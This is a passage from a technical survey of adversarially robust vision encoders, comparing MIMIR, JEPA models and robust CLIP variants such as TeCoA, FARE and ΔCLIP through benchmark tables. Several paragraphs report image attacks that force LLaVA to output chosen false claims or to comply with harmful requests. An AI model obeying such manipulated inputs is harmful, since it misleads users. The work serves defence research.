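The fairest comparison is between MIMIR and an ordinary MAE with the same network and the same adversarial finetuning (AFF). These are CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at 8/255, after 800 epochs of pretraining and 100 of AFF. ConViT is a transformer with some of the built-in structure of a convolutional network.

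| Network | Clean, MAE → MIMIR | Robust, MAE → MIMIR |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 79.89% → 84.82% | 44.27% → 52.96% |
| ViT-S | 85.97% → 88.11% | 50.49% → 53.18% |
| ViT-B | 88.86% → 89.30% | 52.42% → 54.55% |
| ConViT-T | 75.49% → 80.74% | 41.12% → 45.04% |
| ConViT-S | 86.43% → 87.49% | 51.13% → 52.54% |
| ConViT-B | 89.03% → 89.30% | 54.25% → 55.64% |

MIMIR does better than ordinary masked pretraining in every row, but by only one to three points for the larger networks. Most of its 27-point gain over random weights with ViT-S therefore comes from ordinary masked pretraining. The nearly nine-point gain for the tiny ViT-T is less certain, because ViT-T scored 57.51% under PGD here but never more than 50.40% when Xu and colleagues tried five learning rates with half as much finetuning.

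An ablation of MIMIR with a ViT-T on CIFAR-10, using PGD, separated the effect of the attack from that of the penalty. Robust accuracy was 42.31% with an ordinary MAE, 46.28% with the attack alone and 47.60% with both. Using ten attack steps instead of one during pretraining gave slightly worse accuracy (45.77%). The penalty helped only at some weights, and weights ten times smaller or 100 times larger were worse than no penalty. Changing only the learning rate in finetuning raised MIMIR's result by up to 2.8 points, more than the 1.3 points from the penalty.

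On ImageNet, a ViT-S with one-step adversarial finetuning reached 35.64% robust accuracy after MAE pretraining and 37.22% after MIMIR pretraining. MIMIR with its attack but without its penalty reached only 19.32%, because one-step training sometimes fails suddenly and leaves a network open to stronger attacks. With two-step finetuning, this version reached 36.90% and full MIMIR reached 38.16%. Finetuning with a stronger attack and for 300 epochs instead of 100 mattered much more than either part of MIMIR, raising the full method's robust accuracy from 38.16% to 46.10%.

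An encoder pretrained with MIMIR keeps almost no robustness when it is finetuned on clean images. After five epochs of clean finetuning on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 0.55% with MIMIR and 0.01% with MAE. MIMIR therefore prepares a network for supervised adversarial training but doesn't replace it. It does shorten that training, since five or ten epochs of adversarial finetuning came close to the result of 100.

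Unlike De³, MIMIR has no cleaning step at test time, so standard attacks apply to it directly. Xu and colleagues also tried an attack that raises both the classification loss and the information penalty. It lowered ViT-S's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 56.63% to 56.31%. An attack on the features alone left accuracy at 78.41%, which they take as a sign of robust features, but accuracy under a feature attack is a poor estimate of robust accuracy.

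### The strongest ImageNet results

The later version of MIMIR includes results for several larger or newer architectures. All figures below are for ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, and each row compares MIMIR with another adversarially trained network of the same architecture.

| Network | MIMIR, clean | MIMIR, robust | Rival, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (22 million weights) | 71.00% | 46.10% | 44.04% |
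| ViT-B (87 million) | 76.32% | 54.28% | 50.30% |
| ViT-B with convolutional input layers | 76.32% | 55.08% | 54.66% |
| ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network | 72.50% | 48.76% | 48.60% |
| Swin-B (88 million) | 76.62% | 55.90% | 56.16% |
| Swin-L (about 200 million) | 78.62% | 59.68% | 59.56% |

MIMIR's advantage is clearest for plain transformers. In the first two rows, where both methods used the same attack and 300 epochs of finetuning, MIMIR leads by two and four points. The other rows are close to ties. The lead for Swin-L is six images out of the 5,000 in the test set, although MIMIR was finetuned for 100 epochs there and the other method for 300.

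This pattern suggests that masked pretraining mainly helps a plain ViT learn from data that neighbouring pixels are related, an assumption already built into convolutional layers and Swin's local windows.

### Predictive encoders

Joint embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), such as I-JEPA, predict the features of hidden image regions instead of their pixels. If MAE's fragility came only from predicting pixels, JEPA encoders should be more robust. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) tests four of them, trained on 78,468 chest X-rays. The tests include two attacks that use only the model's outputs, as well as noise and changes in brightness and contrast.

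In the worst case, the cosine similarity between an image's original and altered features fell to 0.33. An attack on I-JEPA caused the largest loss in diagnostic performance, a drop of 0.12 in AUROC, which is the chance that a model ranks an image with a disease above one without it. Attacks with access to the network's gradients would probably do more damage. The results don't include a masked autoencoder, so they can't show whether predicting features is safer than predicting pixels.

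Finetuning on both clean and perturbed images raised the similarity above 0.97 in nearly every case and improved I-JEPA's AUROC on perturbed images by up to 0.10. Replacing the features with a limited set of codes from a codebook trained only on clean images made all four models worse on perturbed images.

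## Robust CLIP and other image–text encoders

CLIP's training targets are captions, which describe what an image shows, unlike the augmented views or hidden pixels used in other pretraining methods. RoCL's attack may only move one cat image's features towards another's, but an attack on CLIP can move them away from "a cat asleep on a sofa" and towards "a dog on a lawn". A successful attack on CLIP has therefore probably crossed a class boundary, even though the images have no class labels. CLIP still has false negatives, because a large batch usually contains several captions about cats.

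Text also supplies the classifier. Let $\phi$ be the image encoder, $\psi$ the text encoder and $t_k$ a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for class $k$. CLIP picks the class with the highest score

$$s_k(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big).$$

This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled images from the target dataset. It also needs no SLF, since the text vectors replace the trained linear layer. An attacker only has to raise a wrong class's score above the right one's. The standard CLIP with a ViT-L/14, a transformer of about 300 million weights, classifies 74.9% of ImageNet images correctly, but none under attack at 2/255.

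### Three training objectives

The first method for making CLIP robust was TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. It keeps the text encoder fixed and finetunes the image encoder on attacked, labelled images:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{\exp s_y(x+\delta)}{\sum_k \exp s_k(x+\delta)}.$$

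This is supervised adversarial training with class names in place of a trained last layer. Mao and colleagues report that it raised robust accuracy by more than 31 points, averaged across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. They also tried training a visual prompt (an extra learned input) instead of the encoder's weights, which worked better than finetuning only when training used no text. Their original settings were mild. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that they used two PGD steps and a budget of 1/255, and that later work got better results with ten steps and a different optimiser.

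FARE needs neither labels nor text. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, finetune the image encoder so that its features for an attacked image stay close to the features $\phi_0(x)$ that the original CLIP gives the clean image:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

Like the second stage of DeACL, FARE uses a pretrained encoder's features as labels. But it matches attacked features to the original ones directly, which was the less robust choice in DeACL and ProFeAT. Direct matching suits FARE's different aim of producing an encoder that can replace CLIP in existing systems. The allowed perturbations include $\delta = 0$, so a low loss also keeps the features of clean images close to the originals. If the loss for an image is 0.04, its clean and attacked features both lie within 0.2 of the original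 vector, so they are within 0.4 of each other.

Schlarmann and colleagues prove that staying close to the original features also preserves zero-shot classification. For any text $t$,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_0(x),\psi(t))\big| \le \frac{2}{\|\phi_0(x)\|_2}\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2 .$$

Suppose the original vector has length 10 and its best class leads the runner-up by 0.05. If the new vector is within 0.1 of the original, each score changes by at most 0.02, so the lead shrinks by at most 0.04 and the predicted class stays the same. The proof works for any two vectors, so the limit also applies to the features of an attacked image. It also holds for class names that never appeared in finetuning.

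The third approach puts the attack into CLIP's own loss and trains the image encoder from scratch. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, call the result ΔCLIP. For a batch of images $x_i$ with captions $c_i$, the objective is

$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CLIP}}\big(x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_N+\delta_N;\;c_1,\dots,c_N\big).$$

Because CLIP's loss matches images to captions and captions to images, perturbations to different images can reinforce each other. For example, perturbing a dog image towards a cat image's caption also makes the cat image harder to match. ΔCLIP keeps a text encoder that Wang and colleagues had already trained on clean data and adds a second loss for generating captions.

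| | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target for an attacked image | Its class name | CLIP's features for the clean image | Its caption |
| Starting weights | CLIP, ViT-L/14 | CLIP, ViT-L/14 | None, ViT-H/14 |
| Training images | ImageNet, 2 epochs | ImageNet, 2 epochs | Web images, about 5.8 billion samples |
| Training budget | 2/255 or 4/255 | 2/255 or 4/255 | 4/255, then 8/255 |

The TeCoA column describes the improved version that Schlarmann and colleagues trained for comparison. FARE's finetuning takes about 0.2% of the compute of CLIP's original training. ΔCLIP processed roughly 2,000 times as many images in training as FARE, and took about a week to train on a large cluster of Google's TPUs. To save compute, Wang and colleagues did most of the training on 112 × 112 pixel images with two PGD steps, then moved to larger images and more steps.

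### Zero-shot accuracy at 4/255

Wang and colleagues tested the three encoders on the same images, using the first two attacks in AutoAttack, both gradient-based. They used the TeCoA and FARE versions trained at 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack at 4/255.

| Dataset | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9% → 42.5% | 70.8% → 35.4% | 74.8% → 60.0% |
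| ImageNet-A, photographs that fooled earlier networks | 19.8% → 3.0% | 23.7% → 2.6% | 46.1% → 21.6% |
| ObjectNet, household objects at odd angles | 39.6% → 13.1% | 43.9% → 9.7% | 63.3% → 42.9% |
| Stanford Cars | 37.8% → 8.5% | 63.8% → 12.7% | 91.7% → 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.4% → 29.7% | 76.3% → 27.2% | 95.1% → 68.0% |
| EuroSAT, satellite images | 22.5% → 6.5% | 18.2% → 11.1% | 37.8% → 5.0% |

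ΔCLIP's 60.0% appears to be the highest zero-shot robust accuracy published for ImageNet at this budget. It is 14.8 points below the encoder's clean accuracy. The robust accuracy was measured on 1,000 images, so it could be off by about three points either way. MIMIR's best result is about the same but required ImageNet's labels. TeCoA's result is 17 points lower, even though it isn't zero-shot, since TeCoA trained on ImageNet's classes.

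ΔCLIP has a larger network, larger input images, far more data and a higher final training budget than the other two, so we can't tell from the table how much its loss contributes. Network size probably explains little. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) applied FARE to a ViT-H/14 and got 48.4% on ImageNet at 2/255, barely more than the 47.6% of the ViT-L/14. An even larger ViT-g/14 got only 41.8%, perhaps because they trained it with smaller batches.

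Wang and colleagues say ΔCLIP is robust with little or no loss of clean accuracy, but they compare it with smaller ordinary encoders. In tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, an ordinary ViT-H/14 from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, has 77.2% clean accuracy, 2.4 points above ΔCLIP. The two models' training data differ, so this gap is only a rough estimate of the loss.

The results also vary a lot between datasets. ΔCLIP loses less than four points on cars, probably because web pages contain many captioned photographs of cars for sale. It is less robust than either finetuned encoder on satellite images.

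Schlarmann and colleagues provide better evidence for comparing TeCoA with FARE because they used the same network, images and attack for both and averaged the results over 13 datasets besides ImageNet.

| Encoder (training budget) | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
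| FARE (2/255) | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

TeCoA's use of labels gives it a large advantage on ImageNet. On other datasets, FARE is about seven points more accurate on clean images, and the two are nearly equal under attack when trained at 4/255.

FARE's half-point lead there comes almost entirely from one dataset, PCAM, where the task is to tell whether a tissue sample contains a tumour. FARE's accuracy on it is 50.0% without an attack and 50.2% with one. An encoder would get these scores if it gave nearly every image the same answer and no attack could change that answer. Without PCAM, both methods average about 31% under attack. FARE does preserve clean accuracy better.

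### Effects on multimodal language models

LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, passes an image through CLIP, converts the features with a small connecting network and feeds them to a language model. Because FARE's features stay close to CLIP's, a user can replace CLIP with FARE without changing the rest of LLaVA. ΔCLIP was not trained to match CLIP's features, so Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA with it from the start.

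The next table gives their results without an attack and with one at 4/255. The attacker has access to the whole system and tries to make its answers worse. The captioning score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions and isn't a percentage.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions (COCO) | Questions (VQAv2) | Questions about text in images (TextVQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.7 → 4.4 | 71.5% → 0.3% | 37.0% → 0.0% |
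| TeCoA (4/255) | 94.0 → 41.1 | 61.8% → 31.3% | 19.5% → 10.5% |
| FARE (4/255) | 106.8 → 52.8 | 66.4% → 30.5% | 26.2% → 10.2% |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 → 100.1 | 74.8% → 59.6% | 42.7% → 29.8% |

The encoders rank much as they do in zero-shot classification. FARE keeps more clean performance than TeCoA and is more robust on captions, but the two are about equally robust on questions. ΔCLIP scores by far the highest under attack. Schlarmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second model, OpenFlamingo, where FARE's average score was 5.6 points above TeCoA's without an attack and 0.6 points above it under an attack at 4/255.

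A robust encoder also protects against attacks that try to force a particular answer. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce six chosen sentences, including false claims about vaccines and a link to a website, on 25 images each. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the attack succeeded every time, even at 2/255. With TeCoA or FARE encoders trained at 4/255, attacks at 4/255 never succeeded. They used 10,000 attack steps, but an attack with 500 steps was much less successful against undefended models.

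A model that makes little use of the image also resists this attack, so a low success rate doesn't always mean the encoder is good. At 16/255, Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded 27% of the time with TeCoA and 65% with FARE. They suspect TeCoA did better partly because LLaVA with the TeCoA encoder tends to write captions that have little to do with the picture. Under the same kind of attack at 4/255, captions scored 65 with TeCoA, 80 with FARE and 121 with ΔCLIP.

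Both finetuned encoders make LLaVA more likely to report objects that are not in the image. Schlarmann and colleagues measured these errors on POPE using the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and invented objects. LLaVA scored 84.5 with CLIP, 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA. They also tested images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. At a perturbation size of 16/255, 24 of 40 requests succeeded with CLIP, 15 with FARE and 14 with TeCoA. Without an attack, 12 to 14 succeeded with each encoder. They call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

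### Why class labels damage unrelated tasks

Schlarmann and colleagues give two reasons why TeCoA harms other tasks more than FARE does. TeCoA's loss depends only on the scores for ImageNet's 1,000 class names, and only on whether the correct class scores highest. ImageNet has classes such as "sports car" and "minivan" but none for most individual models, so finetuning can blur the difference between two makes of saloon without raising the loss. Discarding such details may even help if an attack can change them easily. TeCoA's clean accuracy on Stanford Cars fell from 77.9% to 37.9%. FARE's fell only to 63.8%, because its loss penalizes any change in the features.

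The second reason is that TeCoA can double the length of one image's feature vector and halve another's without penalty, because cosine similarity ignores length. This doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but LLaVA's connecting network receives the vectors at their actual length. Retraining that network could fix this problem, but it couldn't restore details that the encoder no longer represents.

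A retraining experiment supports the first explanation. In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) finetuned a smaller ViT-B/32 on ImageNet at 4/255 with FARE, TeCoA and two extensions of TeCoA. The extensions are PMG, which adds guidance from the original model, and TGA, which adds a term for the image regions that match the text. On the 13 other datasets, the three label-based methods (TeCoA, PMG and TGA) had clean accuracy between 40.7% and 42.6%, compared with 47.6% for FARE. On Stanford Cars, they scored between 6% and 9%, compared with 28% for FARE. Embedding length can't explain this gap, since zero-shot classification ignores it.

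Encoders that first had adversarial image–text pretraining provide similar evidence. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compares two versions of such an encoder in LLaVA, one straight from pretraining and one after further adversarial finetuning on ImageNet's labels. The networks are the same size, and LLaVA had its usual training with each. Finetuning lowered the TextVQA score without an attack from 42.3% to 21.0%. Reading words in a photograph is of little use for ImageNet classification, so finetuning on its labels did not train the encoder to keep that ability. Finetuning also reduced robustness in captioning, lowering the average score under the paper's strongest attack from 44.2 to 32.9.

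The choice of finetuning images may matter as well as the loss. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) attributes the weak transfer of robustness to both. Its method, AdvFLYP, finetunes CLIP by matching attacked web images with their captions, which applies ΔCLIP's idea at the scale of finetuning. Because web captions are noisy, AdvFLYP adds penalties that keep the model's outputs for attacked images from drifting. Penalizing drift in the matching scores improved robustness, and penalizing it in the features improved clean accuracy.

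### Combining labels with feature matching

Since TeCoA and FARE have different strengths, Nguyen and colleagues train both at once. In their method, CARE, one copy of CLIP learns with TeCoA's loss and another with FARE's. Each also learns to agree with the other on clean images, so that their weights don't drift apart. After every step, CARE updates a third network with a slow average of the two:

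$$\theta \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta + 0.001\left(\tfrac12\theta_{\text{TeCoA}}+\tfrac12\theta_{\text{FARE}}\right).$$

With a ViT-L/14 trained and tested at 4/255, CARE reached 47.1% robust accuracy on ImageNet and 34.5% on the 13 other datasets, each about two to three points above the better of TeCoA and FARE. Its clean accuracy was 78.1% on ImageNet and 62.2% on the other datasets. Nguyen and colleagues probably copied the TeCoA and FARE figures from Schlarmann and colleagues, since they are identical, so differences in training could account for part of the gain.

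The ViT-B/32 experiment, in which every method was retrained, is more reliable. CARE reached 61.1% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 57.8% for TeCoA, and 25.6% robust accuracy on the other datasets, compared with 23.5% for FARE. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet was 3.2 points lower than TeCoA's. At this model size, averaging therefore gives a better compromise but loses some of TeCoA's robustness on ImageNet. CARE transfers better but requires ImageNet's labels.

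Another way to limit the damage is to change less of the network. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) concentrates its defence, R-Adapt, on the early layers. The paper reports average clean accuracy of 64% to 67% over 16 datasets, against 49% to 56% for earlier methods. With perturbations of up to 1/255, the strongest version of R-Adapt was 8.5 points more accurate than FARE under one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks.

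### Stronger attacks on the complete system

FARE's compatibility with CLIP may limit its robustness. Malik and colleagues argue that an encoder whose features must stay close to those of a fragile network can't rearrange them to be more robust. They compared FARE with AdvXLCLIP-L, which has the same ViT-L/14 design but had adversarial image–text pretraining on web data. Their attack, which is stronger than those in most earlier work, tries to push the model away from several correct captions or answers in turn, then attacks the images that withstood it again at higher numerical precision. The scores below are averages over two captioning datasets and four question datasets, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

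| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions: no attack | Single attack | Strong attack | Questions: no attack | Single attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE (4/255) | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |

The stronger attack removes two thirds of FARE's remaining captioning score but only about a third of AdvXLCLIP-L's. Adversarial pretraining therefore has a clear advantage when the networks are the same size, though much of it isn't visible under a weak attack. FARE also trained on far fewer images, so this comparison doesn't prove that matching CLIP's features limits FARE's robustness.

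Malik and colleagues conclude that pretraining on captions matters more than scale. They cite a ViT-B/16 adversarially trained on ImageNet alone, which did worse than FARE inside LLaVA. But that network is small and saw little data. They didn't test a large encoder trained on web images without captions, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of captions from that of scale. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) had already put encoders with 632 million and 1 billion parameters into LLaVA, but those also began with image–text pretraining.

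The two teams that tested targeted attacks at 8/255 got conflicting results for FARE. Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded in 1.7% of cases, while Malik and colleagues found that such attacks largely succeeded. Malik and colleagues used twice as many attack steps (10,000 instead of 5,000) and a version of FARE retrained on larger images. Either difference might explain the conflict, but the 1.7% figure is not safe to rely on.

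Adversarially training the rest of LLaVA helps only if the encoder is already robust. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, this training lowered Malik and colleagues' captioning score without an attack from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the strong attack was zero. Wang and colleagues' model failed completely in the same setup. With a robust encoder, the extra training raised Malik and colleagues' question-answering score under the strong attack from 25.9% to 30.2%. It raised Wang and colleagues' VQAv2 accuracy at 8/255 from 41.1% to 52.4%, but lowered accuracy without an attack by five points. Wang and colleagues also let the encoder keep learning slowly during this stage. When Malik and colleagues let their encoder change, their captioning score under the strong attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1.

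### Robust text encoders

An attacker may also be able to change the text, for instance by misspelling a search query. All three objectives above leave the text encoder as it was. Abad Rocamora and colleagues extend FARE to text with a method called LEAF. It finetunes the text encoder so that a sentence $t'$ with up to $k$ altered characters keeps the features of the original sentence $t$:

$$\min_{\psi}\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\max_{d(t,t')\le k}\big\|\psi(t')-\psi_0(t)\big\|_2^2 .$$

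Here $d$ counts the characters inserted, deleted or replaced. PGD can't solve the inner problem because characters are discrete, so it can't take small steps between them. LEAF instead tries a space in 50 random positions, keeps the position that raises the loss most, and then tries 50 random characters there. This takes about 3 seconds per batch, compared with 15 to 118 seconds for an earlier attack, and produces almost the same robustness.

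Changing one letter can alter the meaning of a text, as when "cat" becomes "car", while small pixel changes rarely alter the meaning of an image. An encoder needs to give the two words different features, so LEAF excludes changes that create a new English word. Without this rule, finetuning lowered clean ImageNet accuracy to 65.5%, nine points below FARE's.

The next table shows combinations of ordinary and robust encoders in a CLIP ViT-L/14. Image attacks have a budget of 2/255, and text attacks may change one character of a news article that the model classifies by topic.

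| Robust image encoder | Robust text encoder | ImageNet, clean → attacked | News topics, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 76.4% → 0.0% | 74.4% → 44.7% |
| Yes (FARE) | No | 74.7% → 47.6% | 78.7% → 44.5% |
| No | Yes (LEAF) | 73.4% → 0.0% | 73.9% → 60.1% |
| Yes (FARE) | Yes (LEAF) | 72.6% → 46.0% | 78.0% → 63.2% |

The robust image and text encoders each protect only their own input. They can be used together, which lowers the ImageNet score by about two points. Abad Rocamora and colleagues could train them separately because each stays close to the original CLIP. In image search, after an attack changed two characters in the query, the robust pair ranked the correct image first 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the original CLIP.

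They did not test attacks that alter an image and its text together, which might expose weaknesses that neither encoder has alone. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) does test such attacks. An image perturbation made against one wording of the text may also fail against another. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) finetunes on images attacked with richer descriptions of each class, so that the perturbations depend less on the exact wording.

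### Other encoders and naturally difficult images

Nearly all of this work uses CLIP. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) also tests its defence on ALIGN, another image–text encoder, and on ResNet-based versions of CLIP. SigLIP and its successor SigLIP2, which many newer multimodal models use, have had much less attention.

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of naturally difficult images, reports that SigLIP2 performs better on them than CLIP does, while adversarially finetuned CLIP often performs worse than ordinary CLIP. Wang and colleagues also found lower accuracy after adversarial finetuning on ImageNet-A. Without an attack, ordinary CLIP classifies 70.8% of the images correctly, compared with 23.7% for FARE and 19.8% for TeCoA when both are trained at 4/255. Training at 2/255 raises these to 40.6% and 32.5%. ΔCLIP reaches 46.1%,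 close to the 46.5% of an ordinary OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, so much of the loss probably comes from finetuning on ImageNet rather than from adversarial training itself.
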